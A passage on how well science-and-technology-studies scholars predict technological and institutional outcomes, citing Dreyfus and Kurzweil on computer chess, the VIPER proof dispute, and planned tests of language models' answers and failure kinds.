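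The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an ally of Collins in criticizing AI, predicted that no computer would ever beat a chess grandmaster. Collins says Dreyfus wasn't as wrong as he appears, because he argued from what people knew at the time and the strength of brute calculation surprised everyone. But in 1990 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world champion by 2000, and one did in 1997. Kurzweil had extrapolated from the improvement in chess programs, and his prediction was more accurate than the one Dreyfus based on a theory of human skill.

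STS scholars can make specific predictions about institutions. In 1987 the Edinburgh sociologist Donald MacKenzie and two colleagues predicted that a court would one day have to rule on what counts as a mathematical proof. In 1991 Charter Technologies sued Britain's Ministry of Defence over the claim that engineers had proved the design of a microprocessor, VIPER, correct. The sociologists had anticipated the dispute, but the company went into liquidation before the case was heard, so no judge had to decide the question.

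Some recent work could become a fair test of the field's expertise on AI outcomes. In April 2025 Collins and Thorne asked 18 language models whether vaccines cause autism, and all answered no. They plan to repeat the question to see whether the US health secretary's research drive changes the text that models draw on, and therefore their answers. *More problems of large language models* (2026) sorts the failures of language models into 13 kinds, with an example of each. Its authors could give the probability that each kind will still be common in 2028, and ask some AI engineers to do the same.
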